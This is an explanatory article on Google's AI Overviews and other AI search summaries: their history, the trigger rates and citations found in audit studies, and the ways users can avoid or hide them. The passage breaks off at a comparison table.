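# AI-generated search summaries and whether people can opt out of them

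## What are AI-generated search summaries, and where did they come from?

An AI-generated search summary is a short answer to a search query, written by a computer program and shown above the search engine's list of links. The one most people have seen is Google's AI Overview. It appears on the ordinary results page without the user asking for it, and Google offers no setting to remove it.

The program is a language model, software that has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow which, and can therefore write fluently about almost anything. A language model relying only on its training can write false statements as fluently as true ones, so for Overviews Google first runs searches and then has the model write its answer from the web pages they return. This is called grounding. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes the result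 as closer to a summary built into search than to a chatbot's reply. Google uses a custom model from its Gemini family alongside its ordinary ranking system and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Overviews are designed to include citations so that, in principle, a reader can trace every claim to a page the system retrieved.

### What a person sees

When someone types a question like "why do cats knead blankets" into Google, the results page often has an AI-generated summary at the top, though not every query gets one. The summary is labeled "AI Overview" and consists of a few sentences or a bulleted list, with links to the pages the text draws on. Google cuts long summaries short and adds a "Show more" button. Xu and colleagues, who collected thousands of Overviews with an automated browser, had to make the browser press that button before they could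 save the whole text.

On a phone, the button also opens a larger view with a box marked "Ask anything", according to Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. Typing a follow-up question there takes the user into AI Mode, Google's separate conversational search interface, where a generated answer replaces the list of results.

The organic results are further down the page. These are unpaid links, in the order set by Google's ranking system, and search engines used to consist mostly of them. A zero-click search is one in which the user clicks no link, such as when the Overview answers the question about the cat and the person closes the tab.

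Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI Overviews*, distinguishes ads above or below an Overview from ads inside it. Ads above or below run in every market that has the feature, more than 200 by Google's count. Ads inside run only in English and only in twelve countries, including the United States, India and Nigeria. Google chooses these inside ads based on the text of the summary as well as the query. They were very rare at first. In November 2025, the monitoring firm Adthena found them at a rate of 0.052% across 25,000 results pages, or about 13 pages.

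### From copied passages to written ones

Google answered questions on its own results page long before it used a language model to do so. It converted currencies, gave the weather and reported football scores. In 2012 it added knowledge panels, which are boxes of facts about a person or place that it fills from the Knowledge Graph. In 2014 it added the featured snippet, a passage that Google copies from one web page and shows above the other results, with a link to that page.

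The featured snippet is the Overview's closest predecessor, and it drew some of the same complaints. Publishers worried that people would read the snippet and not visit the site, and a snippet from a bad page could put a wrong answer at the top of the results. But a snippet was a passage somebody had written, and the reader could open the page and find it there. An Overview may draw on half a dozen pages, and its sentences need not appear on any of them.

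Google first showed its AI-generated search summaries in May 2023 at I/O, its annual developer conference, under the name Search Generative Experience. They were an experiment in Search Labs, Google's program for trying unfinished features, so at first people saw them in Google Search only if they had signed up.

A year later, in May 2024, Google renamed the feature AI Overviews and launched it to users in the United States without requiring them to sign up. Within days, Rijo recounts, people were sharing its failures, the most famous being a suggestion to use glue to keep cheese on pizza, which came from an old forum post. Liz Reid, then head of Search, responded on May 30 that the errors came from misinterpreted queries, missed nuance and "data voids" (subjects with little reliable information on the web), and that the model had not been making things up.

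The embarrassment did not slow the expansion much. In *AI Overviews in Search are coming to more places around the world*, Venkatachary (2024) wrote that the feature first expanded beyond the United States in August 2024, and announced in October that a further expansion would take it past 1 billion users a month. The best outside record of the spread is *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026), for which three MIT researchers ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and collected results for 243 countries and territories. Overviews appeared in 7 of them in 2024 and 229 in 2025. Because the queries were identical, the growth must come from changes Google made, not from people asking different kinds of questions.

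A few places stayed out. Aral and colleagues found no Overviews in France, Turkey, Iran, China or Cuba in 2025. By June 2026 Google's own list of countries had gained Turkey, but it still did not name France, although French was among the more than 90 languages on the same page. (The list also has an unexplained entry for the "Eurozone", so it is hard to be sure what Google intends there.)

### AI Mode and the new search box

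PPC Land's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) traces AI Mode, a separate product, to March 2025, when Google offered it as an experiment to people who paid for its AI subscription. Google opened it to everyone in the United States on May 20, 2025, and to more than 40 other countries in October. For most of that first year, AI Overviews and AI Mode were fairly easy to tell apart, because an Overview appeared above a normal page of results, while AI Mode was a separate place to have a conversation.

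In May 2026 Google connected AI Overviews to AI Mode. *A new era for AI Search*, Google's post from that year's I/O, announced that users could ask a follow-up question from an Overview and continue in AI Mode without losing the context of the original search. The feature went live on phones and computers worldwide the same day. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) describes the combination as "one, seamless AI Search experience".

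In the same announcement, Google introduced what it called the biggest upgrade to its search box in over 25 years. Bloomberg's *Google Revamps Search for AI Era, Debuts Coding Tools* (May 19, 2026) explains the change as a way to handle the longer, more complicated queries that people had been taking to chatbots. The box expands as the user types and accepts images, files, videos and open browser tabs as well as text. It also suggests ways to word a question, going further than the old autocomplete.

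Before the launch, TechRadar's reporter asked Google whether people who wanted nothing to do with AI could decline the new box. According to TechRadar's *This new search box* (2026), Google replied that users would "continue to get a range of results on Search". This fairly describes the results page but doesn't answer the question, and TechRadar concluded that there was no way to opt out of the box. Google seems to think that choosing is itself a burden. In VentureBeat's *Google just redesigned the search box*, a Google executive says the aim is to make sure that most users "don't have to think about where to go". This is convenient for people who would happily take whichever format works best, but less so for people who want links every time, because links and generated answers used to have separate starting points and now share one box.

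### How many people use them

In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly active users and AI Mode had more than 1 billion. Google has used these figures since. AI Overviews had 1.5 billion monthly users in May 2025 and, according to Google's *Alphabet earnings Q2 2025* (2025), over 2 billion that July. Google had published no newer figures for either feature when EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026) reviewed the numbers in October 2026.

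These numbers are good evidence of how many people the summaries reach, but almost no evidence of how many want them. Pichai's speech lists them under a heading about the "momentum" of Google's products, next to products that people choose to open, and doesn't define an active user. Because Overviews appear unasked and have no off switch, the term can hardly mean more than a person who made at least one search that month that produced an Overview. Someone who scrolls past every Overview would presumably count. Engadget's *1.5 billion people see Google's AI Overviews each month* is more accurate because it says only that people "see" them.

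The AI Mode figure is slightly better evidence of choice, since people generally have to open AI Mode or type a further question to get there. How much better is unclear now that the Overview leads into AI Mode. The two figures can't be added together because, as EconoTimes points out, Google has not disclosed how much the two audiences overlap. Neither figure includes people who use Gemini, Google's chatbot, as a separate app. Google's figures are monthly, so they aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly count of 1.2 billion ChatGPT users in September 2026.

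Other search engines besides Google do this too. Microsoft has built answers from Copilot, its AI assistant, into Bing, and the smaller engines DuckDuckGo and Brave show AI answers for some queries. Aral and colleagues also count ChatGPT Search and Perplexity as AI search, though people go to those two specifically for a generated answer.

### What is new about them

A person who opens ChatGPT has chosen to ask a machine and has at least had a chance to wonder how far to trust it. Xu and colleagues contrast this with Overviews, which Google puts into a tool people already use for other things, such as finding a shop's opening hours, checking a symptom, or getting back to a page they read last week. Aral and colleagues use an estimate of more than 5 trillion Google searches a year. Most search habits formed when search engines returned a list of results and users chose which ones to open.

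Aral and colleagues describe the change as one from navigation to synthesis. Under navigation, Google decided which sources to show people, and people decided which to read and whether to believe them. With a summary, the model has already combined the sources and reconciled their differences, so the user gets a single answer. The summary still links to the sources, but opening them is now a way to check an answer the user already has.

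Xu and colleagues go further and suggest that many people may not realize a machine wrote the text. This is a plausible worry rather than a finding, because they don't measure how many people are unaware, and Google does print "AI Overview" above the text. Unrequested answers are not new to search, since nobody asked for knowledge panels or featured snippets either. Google makes a similar comparison on its help page, where it calls Overviews a core feature of Search, "like knowledge panels". The comparison holds for placement but is much weaker for content, because a knowledge panel shows entries from a database and a snippet shows another person's words, whereas an Overview is new text written by Google's own system. A person could reasonably accept panels and snippets and still want to refuse Overviews.

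### Three meanings of "opt out"

Whether someone can opt out of AI-generated search summaries depends on who they are, and news reports often fail to distinguish the different cases. The cat question can illustrate the differences.

Someone searching might want results without a summary, which a user opt-out would provide. Google rules out a general opt-out on its help page: "Features cannot be turned off." Instead, users can select a filter named Web after a search to see only text links. The same page has a switch labeled "AI in Search" that controls sign-ups for Search Labs experiments. People understandably mistake it for an opt-out, but it doesn't affect AI Overviews, which stopped being an experiment in 2024.

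A school district might want to remove summaries for every pupil whose account or device it manages, whatever each pupil would prefer. This is an institutional opt-out, which an administrator controls. The dispute between Google and American schools that began in November 2026 is about this kind of control. Such control can conflict with individual choice, because a district that could switch summaries off would also be deciding for pupils who like them.

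The third party is the veterinary website, whose article on kneading is a source for the summary. If it wants Google to stop using its pages this way, it can use a publisher opt-out. Google began testing one in June 2026 as a switch in Search Console, the service site owners use to manage how their sites appear in Google, and had made it available worldwide by the end of August. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, a site that opts out no longer appears in the generated answers, is no longer used to ground them, and gets no traffic from them.

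Nothing changes for the person with the cat. Google can still write the Overview from other websites and show it at the top of the page. Android Authority's headline *Google will let websites opt out of AI Overviews* is accurate, but a hurried reader could miss the word "websites" and think Google had finally added an off switch for people who search. The opt-out is for website owners, and people who search still have the Web filter.

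## How does a search engine decide when to show a summary and what it says?

Google has explained in general terms how it makes an AI Overview, mostly in guides for website owners who want their pages to appear in one. It has not published the exact rules that determine which searches get an Overview, so outside researchers infer them by sending Google thousands of queries and recording the results.

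### From a query to a summary

Google's systems first decide whether a search should get an AI Overview. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives two conditions: the summary should add something to the ordinary results, and Google should have high confidence in its quality. The search "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", an example from one of Google's guides, looks like a good candidate because a useful answer would draw on several pages.

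According to the same document, Google tries to keep Overviews off "highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics" and limits them where the web has little reliable information. They also may not appear for breaking news. Google's older guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, adds that Overviews "often don't trigger". But Google doesn't define "highly sensitive", state the level of confidence it requires, or say how long a story counts as breaking.

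If the search qualifies, Google uses its core ranking systems to retrieve pages from its index, the stored copy of the web behind its ordinary results. It may also split the search into several related queries, which a model writes and Google runs at the same time. Google calls this query fan-out. For the weedy lawn, Google's examples are searches for good herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and how to prevent weeds from growing. Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, described the same process on a podcast covered by Search Engine Journal, saying that Google retrieves results for each part and combines them into one answer. Google says only that Overviews "may" use fan-out, so outsiders don't know how often this happens or how many extra searches it typically involves.

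A page is eligible for citation if Google has indexed it, Google is allowed to show a snippet from it, and the site has not used the publisher opt-out described earlier.

US antitrust filings describe a Google system named FastSearch, which returns results faster than full Search but at lower quality. According to PPC Land's *ai mode*, Google has not confirmed that AI Mode uses FastSearch for retrieval. It would be a mistake to assume that Overviews use it.

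The custom Gemini model then writes the text, and Google can change that model without users noticing. AI Mode, for example, launched on a version of Gemini 2.0 and moved to Gemini 2.5 within months. Two studies of Overviews a year apart may therefore cover text written by different models.

Google also seems to decide whether to show some summaries after it has written them, though its guides don't describe this as a separate step. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) searched Google for 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy in April 2025. They found 1,272 visible Overviews and another 157 in the pages' code that Google had hidden from the user, so Google had withheld about one in nine of the summaries it had written. Of the hidden summaries, 16% had low relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones.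 The hidden summaries also often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material.

Google cites sources both in the text of an AI Overview and in a separate panel. Across 121 Overviews with recoverable sources, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, found an average of 5.8 pages linked in the text and 7.2 in the panel. The panel always included the pages linked in the text.

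The page cited for a sentence in a summary may not always be where the sentence came from. Google says its models identify more supporting pages "while responses are being generated", so some citations could be pages that Google found to back up a sentence rather than pages the model used to write it. Google doesn't mark which citations are which, so a reader can't tell from the page.

Google places the Overview above the organic results and usually highlights one passage. Hu and colleagues found a highlight in 92.5% of the visible Overviews. In April 2025, a computer displayed up to three sources without a click, while a phone might display none until the user pressed "Show more".

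### What 55,393 searches show about the triggering rules

Xu and colleagues tested the triggering rules on trending searches. Every day from March 13 to April 21, 2026, their crawler collected US queries in 19 categories from Google Trends, Google's public list of searches that are rising in popularity. It then typed each query into Google from a server in Virginia. Each search used a fresh browser with no cookies or history so that earlier searches couldn't influence the results. The crawler typed one character at a time, with random pauses, to look less like a bot.

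Over 40 days, 7,583 of 55,393 searches returned an Overview, a trigger rate of 13.7%. Some queries trended for days and so appear more than once in that total. Giving each of the 32,608 different queries equal weight raises the rate to 16.0%.

Xu and colleagues found that questions triggered an Overview 64.7% of the time and other queries 9.5% of the time. They counted a query as a question if it began with one of 15 words such as "how", "who" or "is". "How" questions triggered an Overview in 84.3% of cases and "why" questions in 73.4%, compared with 47.9% for "who" and 39.8% for "did". This fits Google's stated aim fairly well, since a "how" question usually needs an explanation and a "who" question often needs only a name.

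Longer queries also triggered Overviews more often, even without a question word. Among non-questions, the rate was 38.7% for queries of six or more words and 3.4% for two-word queries. Single-word queries were an exception to the trend, at 9.9%.

The rate varied by topic, from 3.5% for beauty and fashion to 46.1% for hobbies and leisure. It was 26.6% for health, well above average, and 7.5% for politics. Xu and colleagues take the low rate for politics as a sign that Google makes undisclosed editorial choices about sensitive subjects.

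That may be part of it, but another study makes me-too explanations based on the subject alone hard to sustain.

 

In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked Google what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. Overviews appeared for 93.8% of these questions, so Google clearly doesn't withhold summaries from politics as a subject. But trending political queries are usually about something that has just happened, and Google says it limits summaries for breaking news. I think a rule about news explains more of the 7.5% than a rule about politics does, though Google could be applying both.

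### Why other studies get such different numbers

Other researchers have reported trigger rates from 8% to 97%. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study of a month of searches by 900 US adults, found a rate of about 18%. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) found a rate of about 42% in a browser experiment. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reported the highest rate, 97.0%.

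| Study | Searches | Date | Trigger rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grossman and colleagues | Trending topics and related queries | December 2025 | 8.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending US queries | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Searches by a US panel | March 2025 | 18% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Searches in a browser experiment | January–February 2026 | about 42% |
| Grossman and colleagues | 5,000 queries from real users | December 2025 | 51.5% |
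| Hu and colleagues | Baby care and pregnancy questions | April 2025 | 84% |
| Li and colleagues | 499 English queries, mostly general knowledge | June–July 2026 | 97.0% |

An obvious explanation is that some samples contain more questions than others. Xu and colleagues' figures make it possible to check this. If a share *q* of queries are questions, and questions and other queries trigger at the rates they found, the expected overall rate is:

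9.5% × (1 − *q*) + 64.7% × *q* = 9.5% + 55.2% × *q*

In their sample, 7.6% of the queries were questions, which gives 9.5% + 4.2% = 13.7%, as it should. To reach the 42% of the browser experiment, *q* would have to be about 59%. It is hard to believe that so many ordinary searches begin with a question word, since people also use Google to find shops, look up names and get to websites they already know. No value of *q* can produce Hu and colleagues' 84% or Li and colleagues' 97%, because the formula gives at most 64.7%, when every query is a question.

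The formula probably overstates the effect of phrasing, too. People use questions and keywords to search for different things, so the 55-point gap reflects both wording and subject. Grossman and colleagues came closer to separating the two by having Gemini turn 1,000 factual questions, such as "when was the first cell phone call made", into keywords, such as "first cell phone call". The questions triggered Overviews 86.2% of the time and the keywords 76.5%, a gap of about 10 points. Rates this high leave less room for a gap, but the effect is also smaller when measured in odds. Asking a question roughly doubled the odds of an Overview here, while in Xu and colleagues' sample the odds for questions were about 17 times those for other queries. Most of that larger difference must come from what people were asking about.

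Query length explains a little more. Three-quarters of the trending queries had three words or fewer, and short queries rarely trigger Overviews. But even if every query had been five words long, only 33.9% would have triggered one at Xu and colleagues' rates.

Their topic mix was also unusual. Sports made up 51.4% of the searches and triggered Overviews only 9.8% of the time. Without sports, the overall rate rises to just 17.8%. Hobbies and leisure was the only one of the 19 categories with a rate above 42%.

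Xu and colleagues found a lower rate than the browser experiment did, even though their crawl came later and Google has generally been showing more Overviews over time, so the date can't explain that difference. The date may well explain part of the difference between the experiment's 42% and the Pew panel's 18%, since both studies used participants' own searches, made almost a year apart. The Pew researchers recorded the searches in March 2025 but collected the results pages on April 10 and 11, so the 18% describes what Google showed on those days, which may differ from what the panelists saw.

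The best explanation for the low rate is that the queries were trending. Using the same tools in the same month, Grossman and colleagues found Overviews for 51.5% of ordinary queries and 8.1% of trending ones. Among the trending queries, the rate was 4.8% for those that had started trending within the past five days and 12.7% for those that had started earlier. One would expect this pattern if Google waits for reliable pages to accumulate before summarizing a story.

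One of their examples shows why a search engine might wait to show a summary. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, they searched for who had won, and an Overview named Paul the winner. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account made that claim.

Google doesn't withhold summaries for all news, though. The trigger rate Xu and colleagues measured rose to 22.3% on the day they link to the Oscars and 32.1% on the day of the Artemis II launch, a crewed flight around the Moon. Many people may have been asking background questions that older pages could answer, but the daily totals don't show whether they were.

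Li and colleagues' 97% is at the other extreme for similar reasons. They drew their queries from a research collection of real Bing searches, and about two-thirds were general knowledge queries, for which Google has plenty of settled material. They also searched from Milan, while signed in to a Google account, and more recently than the other studies. Their study can't separate these influences. The device seems to matter little. Grossman and colleagues got 51.5% with mobile settings and 52.2% when they repeated part of their test with desktop settings.

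The 42% figure is probably a better guide than the 13.7% figure to how often a typical American saw Overviews in early 2026, because it comes from people's own searches rather than a list of what was in the news. Xu and colleagues' study is more useful for comparing different kinds of queries.

Search engines can also use quite different rules for when to show a summary. Li and colleagues sent the same queries to Baidu, the Chinese search engine, which showed summaries for 82.0% of them in Chinese and 4.0% in English.

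### Which pages the summaries cite

The sources cited in Overviews are often missing from the results just below the summary, although Google describes Overviews as "backed up by top web results". Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in Overviews (a domain is a site's address, such as wikipedia.org) did not appear on the first page of results for the same query, even though that page had about 32 links on average. When only the top ten links were counted, 52% of the cited domains were missing.

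*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same figure for a different set of queries in September 2025. It found that 53% of the domains were outside the top ten organic results and 27% were outside the top 100.

Xu and colleagues conclude that Google selects sources for Overviews by different criteria from those it uses to rank results. Fan-out is a more ordinary explanation for why the sources differ from the top results. A page about pulling up dandelions by hand might rank near the top for "remove weeds without chemicals" but not appear for the original question about fixing a lawn. The page would then be a top result, as Google says, but for a search the user never made. Both explanations could be true, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributes because Google doesn't publish the extra queries behind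 each Overview.

The number of sources varies with the question. Xu and colleagues found a median of 8 references per Overview and a maximum of 32. Kirsten and colleagues found that Overviews with two sources or fewer tended to answer short factual questions, such as a university's motto, while those with more than 30 answered open-ended ones, such as which jobs AI will replace. A few Overviews have no sources. Grossman and colleagues found 56, including one for a request to list the letters of the alphabet. The model presumably produced that answer from its training data.

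### What happens when someone repeats a search

Whether an Overview appears is fairly predictable. Xu and colleagues compared consecutive searches for the same query when it trended on more than one day, which gave them 17,867 pairs. In 95.9% of the pairs, either both searches produced an Overview or neither did. Two unrelated searches would agree about 76% of the time, because most of the searches produced no Overview.

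When both searches produced an Overview, the text was identical in only 0.06% of pairs. The cited pages also changed. Xu and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of pages that both Overviews cited by the number that at least one cited, which gives 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. The average was 0.157, which means that two Overviews with eight sources each would share about two.

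Some of this variation is desirable, because these were trending topics and the news had moved on. To measure the variation that isn't due to the passage of time, Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same moment, with the same device type and location. The overlap was 0.66 for Overviews and 0.78 for organic results. For lists of eight sources, that means roughly six and seven in common, respectively. So the cited pages vary by chance, but much less than Xu and colleagues' comparison across days might suggest.

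The gap between Overviews and organic results grows over longer periods. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their searches after two months, the two sets of Overviews shared 18% of their pages, compared with 45% for organic results.

The exact wording, though, seems to change almost every time, regardless of the news. The evidence comes from the Gemini chatbot, not from Overviews. *Ask Again* (2026) compared answers to the same question, usually collected within a few minutes of each other, and at most 0.062% of Gemini's pairs were identical. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, gives two reasons for such variation: a language model chooses its words partly at random, and the retrieval system may return different pages each time. Sielinski also checked whether the content of the cited pages had changed between searches, and for the most part it had not.

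Summaries can differ in wording and still give the same answer, so the variation often won't matter, but sometimes the answer changes too. Kirsten and colleagues asked several generative search systems questions that called for "yes", "no" or "neither", then repeated them five minutes later. The answer changed in up to 27% of cases, depending on the system.

Small changes to the query also affect the Overview. Grossman and colleagues made edits that kept the meaning the same, such as replacing "what is" with "what's" or adding a question mark. They found that these edits reduced the similarity of an Overview's sources by 29%, compared with 14% for organic results, on a measure that gives more weight to sources near the top of the list. The more the sources changed, the more the text tended to change. A teacher who reads the Overview for a question before class can't assume that the pupils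 will see the same one.

### Who sees the most summaries

Two people looking for the same information can see Overviews at different rates because they phrase their searches differently. Someone who types "why do cats knead blankets" is more likely to get one than someone who types "cat kneading". Chapekis and colleagues found that, in real people's searches, Overviews were more common for queries that were longer, began with a question word, or contained both a noun and a verb.

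Xu and colleagues suspect that people who type full questions tend to know less about the subject and have less experience with searching. If so, Google shows summaries most often to the people least able to notice mistakes in them. This is plausible, but it remains a guess because their crawler collected data about queries and had no users to observe. Google's approach is also defensible, since someone new to a subject may have the most to gain from a short explanation.

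Google redesigned its search box in May 2026 for longer and more complicated queries, which could increase the number of summaries people see. Of the trigger rates in the table, only Li and colleagues' dates from after the redesign.

Typing keywords instead of a question does not reliably prevent a summary. In Grossman and colleagues' test of factual searches, about three-quarters of the keyword versions still produced an Overview.

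## Can a person turn the summaries off or avoid them?

No setting in a Google account removes AI Overviews. A person can still avoid nearly all of them by using a plainer version of Google's results page, hiding the summaries in the browser, or switching to another search engine. These options all take some effort to find and set up, usually more on a phone than on a computer.

### What Google's own settings do

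According to Google's help page, people still could not turn off its AI summaries in June 2026. This had not changed by October 13, when Corbett (2026) described the workarounds in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It*. On November 8, Tangermann (2026) complained in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* that Google was ignoring its users and the schools that wanted a search engine without AI.

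The Search Labs switch used to have a small effect on Overviews. In late 2024, Google said that people who joined the experiment might see Overviews on more searches, but that leaving it "will not disable all AI Overviews". Engadget's *How to turn off Google's AI Overviews in web searches* shows how easily people can be misled about this. Its writer googled how to turn off Overviews in Chrome, and the first result was a Google support page about leaving the experiment, which only mentioned further down that leaving wouldn't turn Overviews off.

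Google's help page now also has a notice that Google is updating the settings for Search. Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* describes only two new settings, and neither turns off the summaries. Search Services History controls whether Google saves a signed-in person's searches, and the AI responses they received, to their account. Turning it off also stops Google from training its generative AI models on that person's future activity, unless the person sends feedback.

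The other setting, Personalized Recommendations, controls whether Google tailors results to the person. Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services* gives the example of an AI response that uses tennis to explain physics. Turning the setting off would presumably remove the tennis comparison but not the AI response.

### The Web filter and `udm=14`

The Web filter is the closest thing Google has to a user opt-out. It is in the same row as Images and News, sometimes under "More", and works on phones and computers. But a person can select it only after searching, when the ordinary results page has already loaded, often with an Overview at the top. The next search from the browser's address bar opens the ordinary page again.

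A short code in the search's web address gets around this. The address of a Google search contains the search terms and codes that specify which kind of results page to return. The code for the Web filter is `udm=14`. According to 9to5Google, people discovered very soon after Google began rolling out Overviews that adding it to the end of the address takes them straight to the filtered page.

A browser can add the code to every search. In Chrome on a computer, Corbett's method is to open "Search engine" in the settings, add an entry under "Site search", give it any name and shortcut, and paste this into the last box:

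`{google:baseURL}search?q=%s&udm=14`

Chrome replaces `%s` with whatever the person types. The last step is to choose "Make default" from the menu beside the new entry. After that, a search for "why do cats knead blankets" in the address bar opens a page of links with no Overview. The change lasts until the person undoes it, but it covers only searches from the address bar, so searches made from Google's home page still return the ordinary results. Microsoft's Edge browser has a similar setting.

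On a phone, the usual substitute is a bookmark. Neowin's *How to remove AI Overviews from Google search (Web, iOS, Android)* explains how to open an empty search with the code already in its address and save it to the home screen. Searches started from that bookmark have no Overviews. The bookmark works on Android and iPhones, but the person has to remember to use it instead of their usual search bar.

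The filter removes a lot besides AI. Corbett no longer saw top news stories or knowledge panels, got far fewer suggestions while typing, and couldn't use the address bar as a calculator. Corbett considered this a minor drawback. But the result is closer to the Google of the early 2000s, so someone who liked Google as it was in 2023 can't get that version back with `udm=14`.

`udm=14` worked in 2024 and still worked when Corbett described it in October 2026. Google could break such tricks by changing its search interface, as Neowin warned. However, the code leads to a filter that Google recommends on its help page, so Google couldn't easily block the code without also changing the filter.

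### Adding "-ai" to a search

Typing "-ai" at the end of a search often removes the Overview. The hyphen makes Google leave out pages containing the word that follows it. This needs no setup on any device, but the person has to type it every time.

Sources disagree about how well it works. Corbett calls it reliable, except for searches about AI itself. Search Engine World's *Turn off Google AI Mode Off?*, written in the week Google launched AI Mode in 2025, found that it often failed, apparently depending on whether the user was signed in and had the Labs switch on. Corbett's account is more recent, but neither writer says how many searches they tried, so "reliable" may only mean it had worked for Corbett so far.

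It isn't obvious why the trick works, since leaving out pages that mention AI shouldn't stop Google from summarizing the rest. Perhaps Google doesn't write Overviews for searches that contain an exclusion command. A small Firefox extension by Vinzes, *negative-ai*, gives this some support. It adds a command that excludes pages with "ai overview" in their titles, and Vinzes reports that this also prevents the summary, at least with Google set to English. If this explanation is right, excluding any word would work, and a person could pick one that no useful page contains.

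The choice of word matters because "-ai" can remove good results. A search for news about hospitals would lose every article that mentions AI in passing. The problem may be worse in French and Italian, where "ai" is an ordinary word (French for "have", as in "j'ai", and Italian for "to the").

Adding a swear word to the query also used to work, but Search Engine World found in the same 2025 test that it no longer did.

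### Hiding a summary versus never requesting one

A browser extension, a small program added to a browser, can remove Overviews and leave the rest of the results page alone. Google still sends the summary with the page, but most of these extensions stop the browser from displaying it. *Bye Bye, Google AI*, by geekinchief, works this way and hides Overviews by default, with options to hide advertisements, videos and discussion threads as well. Knowledge panels and the calculator remain, so an extension is a better choice than the Web filter for someone who objects only to the summary.

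Hiding an AI Overview doesn't stop Google from generating it, so Engadget's writer preferred `udm=14` to avoid unnecessary computing. Both methods remove the text from the page, but hiding it doesn't save the energy and water that some people object to AI using. Someone who hides every Overview may also still count toward Google's user figures, just like someone who scrolls past them.

With `udm=14`, Google probably doesn't write a summary at all, since the filtered page has no place for one. Google hasn't confirmed this, and Hu and colleagues found finished summaries hidden in the page's code, which is a reason for some caution.

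jruns, in *Disable AI*, a Firefox extension, tries to get the benefits of both methods by blocking the requests that fetch the summary. It covers Google, DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and Brave Search, and it also runs in Firefox on Android phones. This approach can save computing only if the browser asks for the summary separately. When the summary arrives as part of the page, an extension has no separate request to block.

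Extensions that hide the Overview also break when Google redesigns its page, because they find the Overview by the labels in the page's code. For example, masswerk's *How to Get Rid of Google AI Overview in Firefox (and Safari)*, published on August 25, 2025, gave readers a single rule that hid any part of a Google page with a particular label. By October, Google had changed the label and the rule no longer worked. The author thought a rule with the new label would work, but readers would have to find that label themselves.

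An extension's developer can do that work for everyone, usually after something has gone wrong. Search Engine World's *Bye Bye, Google AI Updated* reports that an update fixed geekinchief's extension after it had stopped working. The extension's version history shows similar problems. Google began putting some Overviews in the middle of the page, where the extension missed them, and later added another kind after the first result. The release notes also list only 19 supported languages, while Google offers Overviews in more than 90.

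Extensions also pose a privacy risk. To edit Google's results page, an extension needs permission to read it, so it could also see what the person searches for. geekinchief declares that the extension collects no data, and some other extensions have public code, but most people have no practical way to check.

The Brave browser can now hide AI summaries without an extension. TechIssuesToday reports that Brave's "Anti-AI Search Filters" remove the summaries on several search engines, on both phones and computers. Users turn the filters on under "Content Filtering" in the browser's Shields settings. This may be the simplest choice for someone who wants to keep using Google's ordinary results page on a phone, though it means changing browsers.

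### Search engines that have an off switch

Some other search engines let people turn summaries off. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist writes short answers, which people can choose to see often, sometimes, on demand or never. The default is "sometimes", so DuckDuckGo users also get summaries without asking. But the setting is behind a gear icon in the corner of each answer, where someone annoyed by the answer is likely to look. The company's chatbot, Duck.ai, has a separate switch, according to DuckDuckGo's opt-out instructions.

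Turning the summaries off in one browser or app doesn't turn them off in others. Lireo's *How to Turn off DuckDuckGo's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assist Feature for Search* advises readers to change the setting in every browser they use and in the DuckDuckGo app. Websites usually store such a setting in a cookie, a small file in the browser, so clearing cookies erases it.

DuckDuckGo also has a second search address, with "noai" in front of the usual one. The company describes it as the same search with every AI feature off and AI-generated images filtered out as far as possible. It promises to keep that address free of any AI features it adds later, which is a stronger commitment than a switch for one feature that may not apply to the next. Manila Bulletin's *DuckDuckGo's 'No AI' search is surging* (2026) reports that new extensions for Chrome and Firefox make the address the browser's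 default search.

Kagi, a search engine funded by subscriptions instead of ads, mostly shows AI summaries only when the user asks for one. Kagi's *Quick Answer* explains that a summary appears when the person selects a button, presses the "q" key or ends the query with a question mark. A person who types the question mark out of habit, as in "why do cats knead blankets?", will get a summary without meaning to request one, so CivAI's *How to*, a short guide to avoiding Overviews, isn't quite right to call Kagi's AI tools "entirely opt-in". A setting turns off the question-mark rule but leaves the button.

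Brave Search, from the same company as the browser, has a switch called "Answer with AI", but it seems less dependable. In *Is there a way to turn off Brave AI at my desktop?*, a discussion on the company's forum, one participant says that Brave Search has no user accounts, so clearing cookies erases the choice. In another thread, *Brave Search still answering with AI despite the setting being turned off?*, someone who appears to work for Brave acknowledges open problems with the switch "not always being respected" and says that some queries use a different summary feature, which the switch might not cover. They couldn't reproduce the problem with the query in question, and Brave may have fixed it since.

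Switching search engines also changes the search results, so it is a bigger step than hiding the summary box. CivAI considers the alternatives comparable to Google or better, but gives no test results. A person could try one for a week and go back to Google for searches that fail.

### How the methods compare

"Persists" in the table means that the person doesn't have to repeat the method for each search.

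| Method | Can an ordinary user find it? | Does it persist? | Does it work on a phone? | Does it remove every generated answer? |
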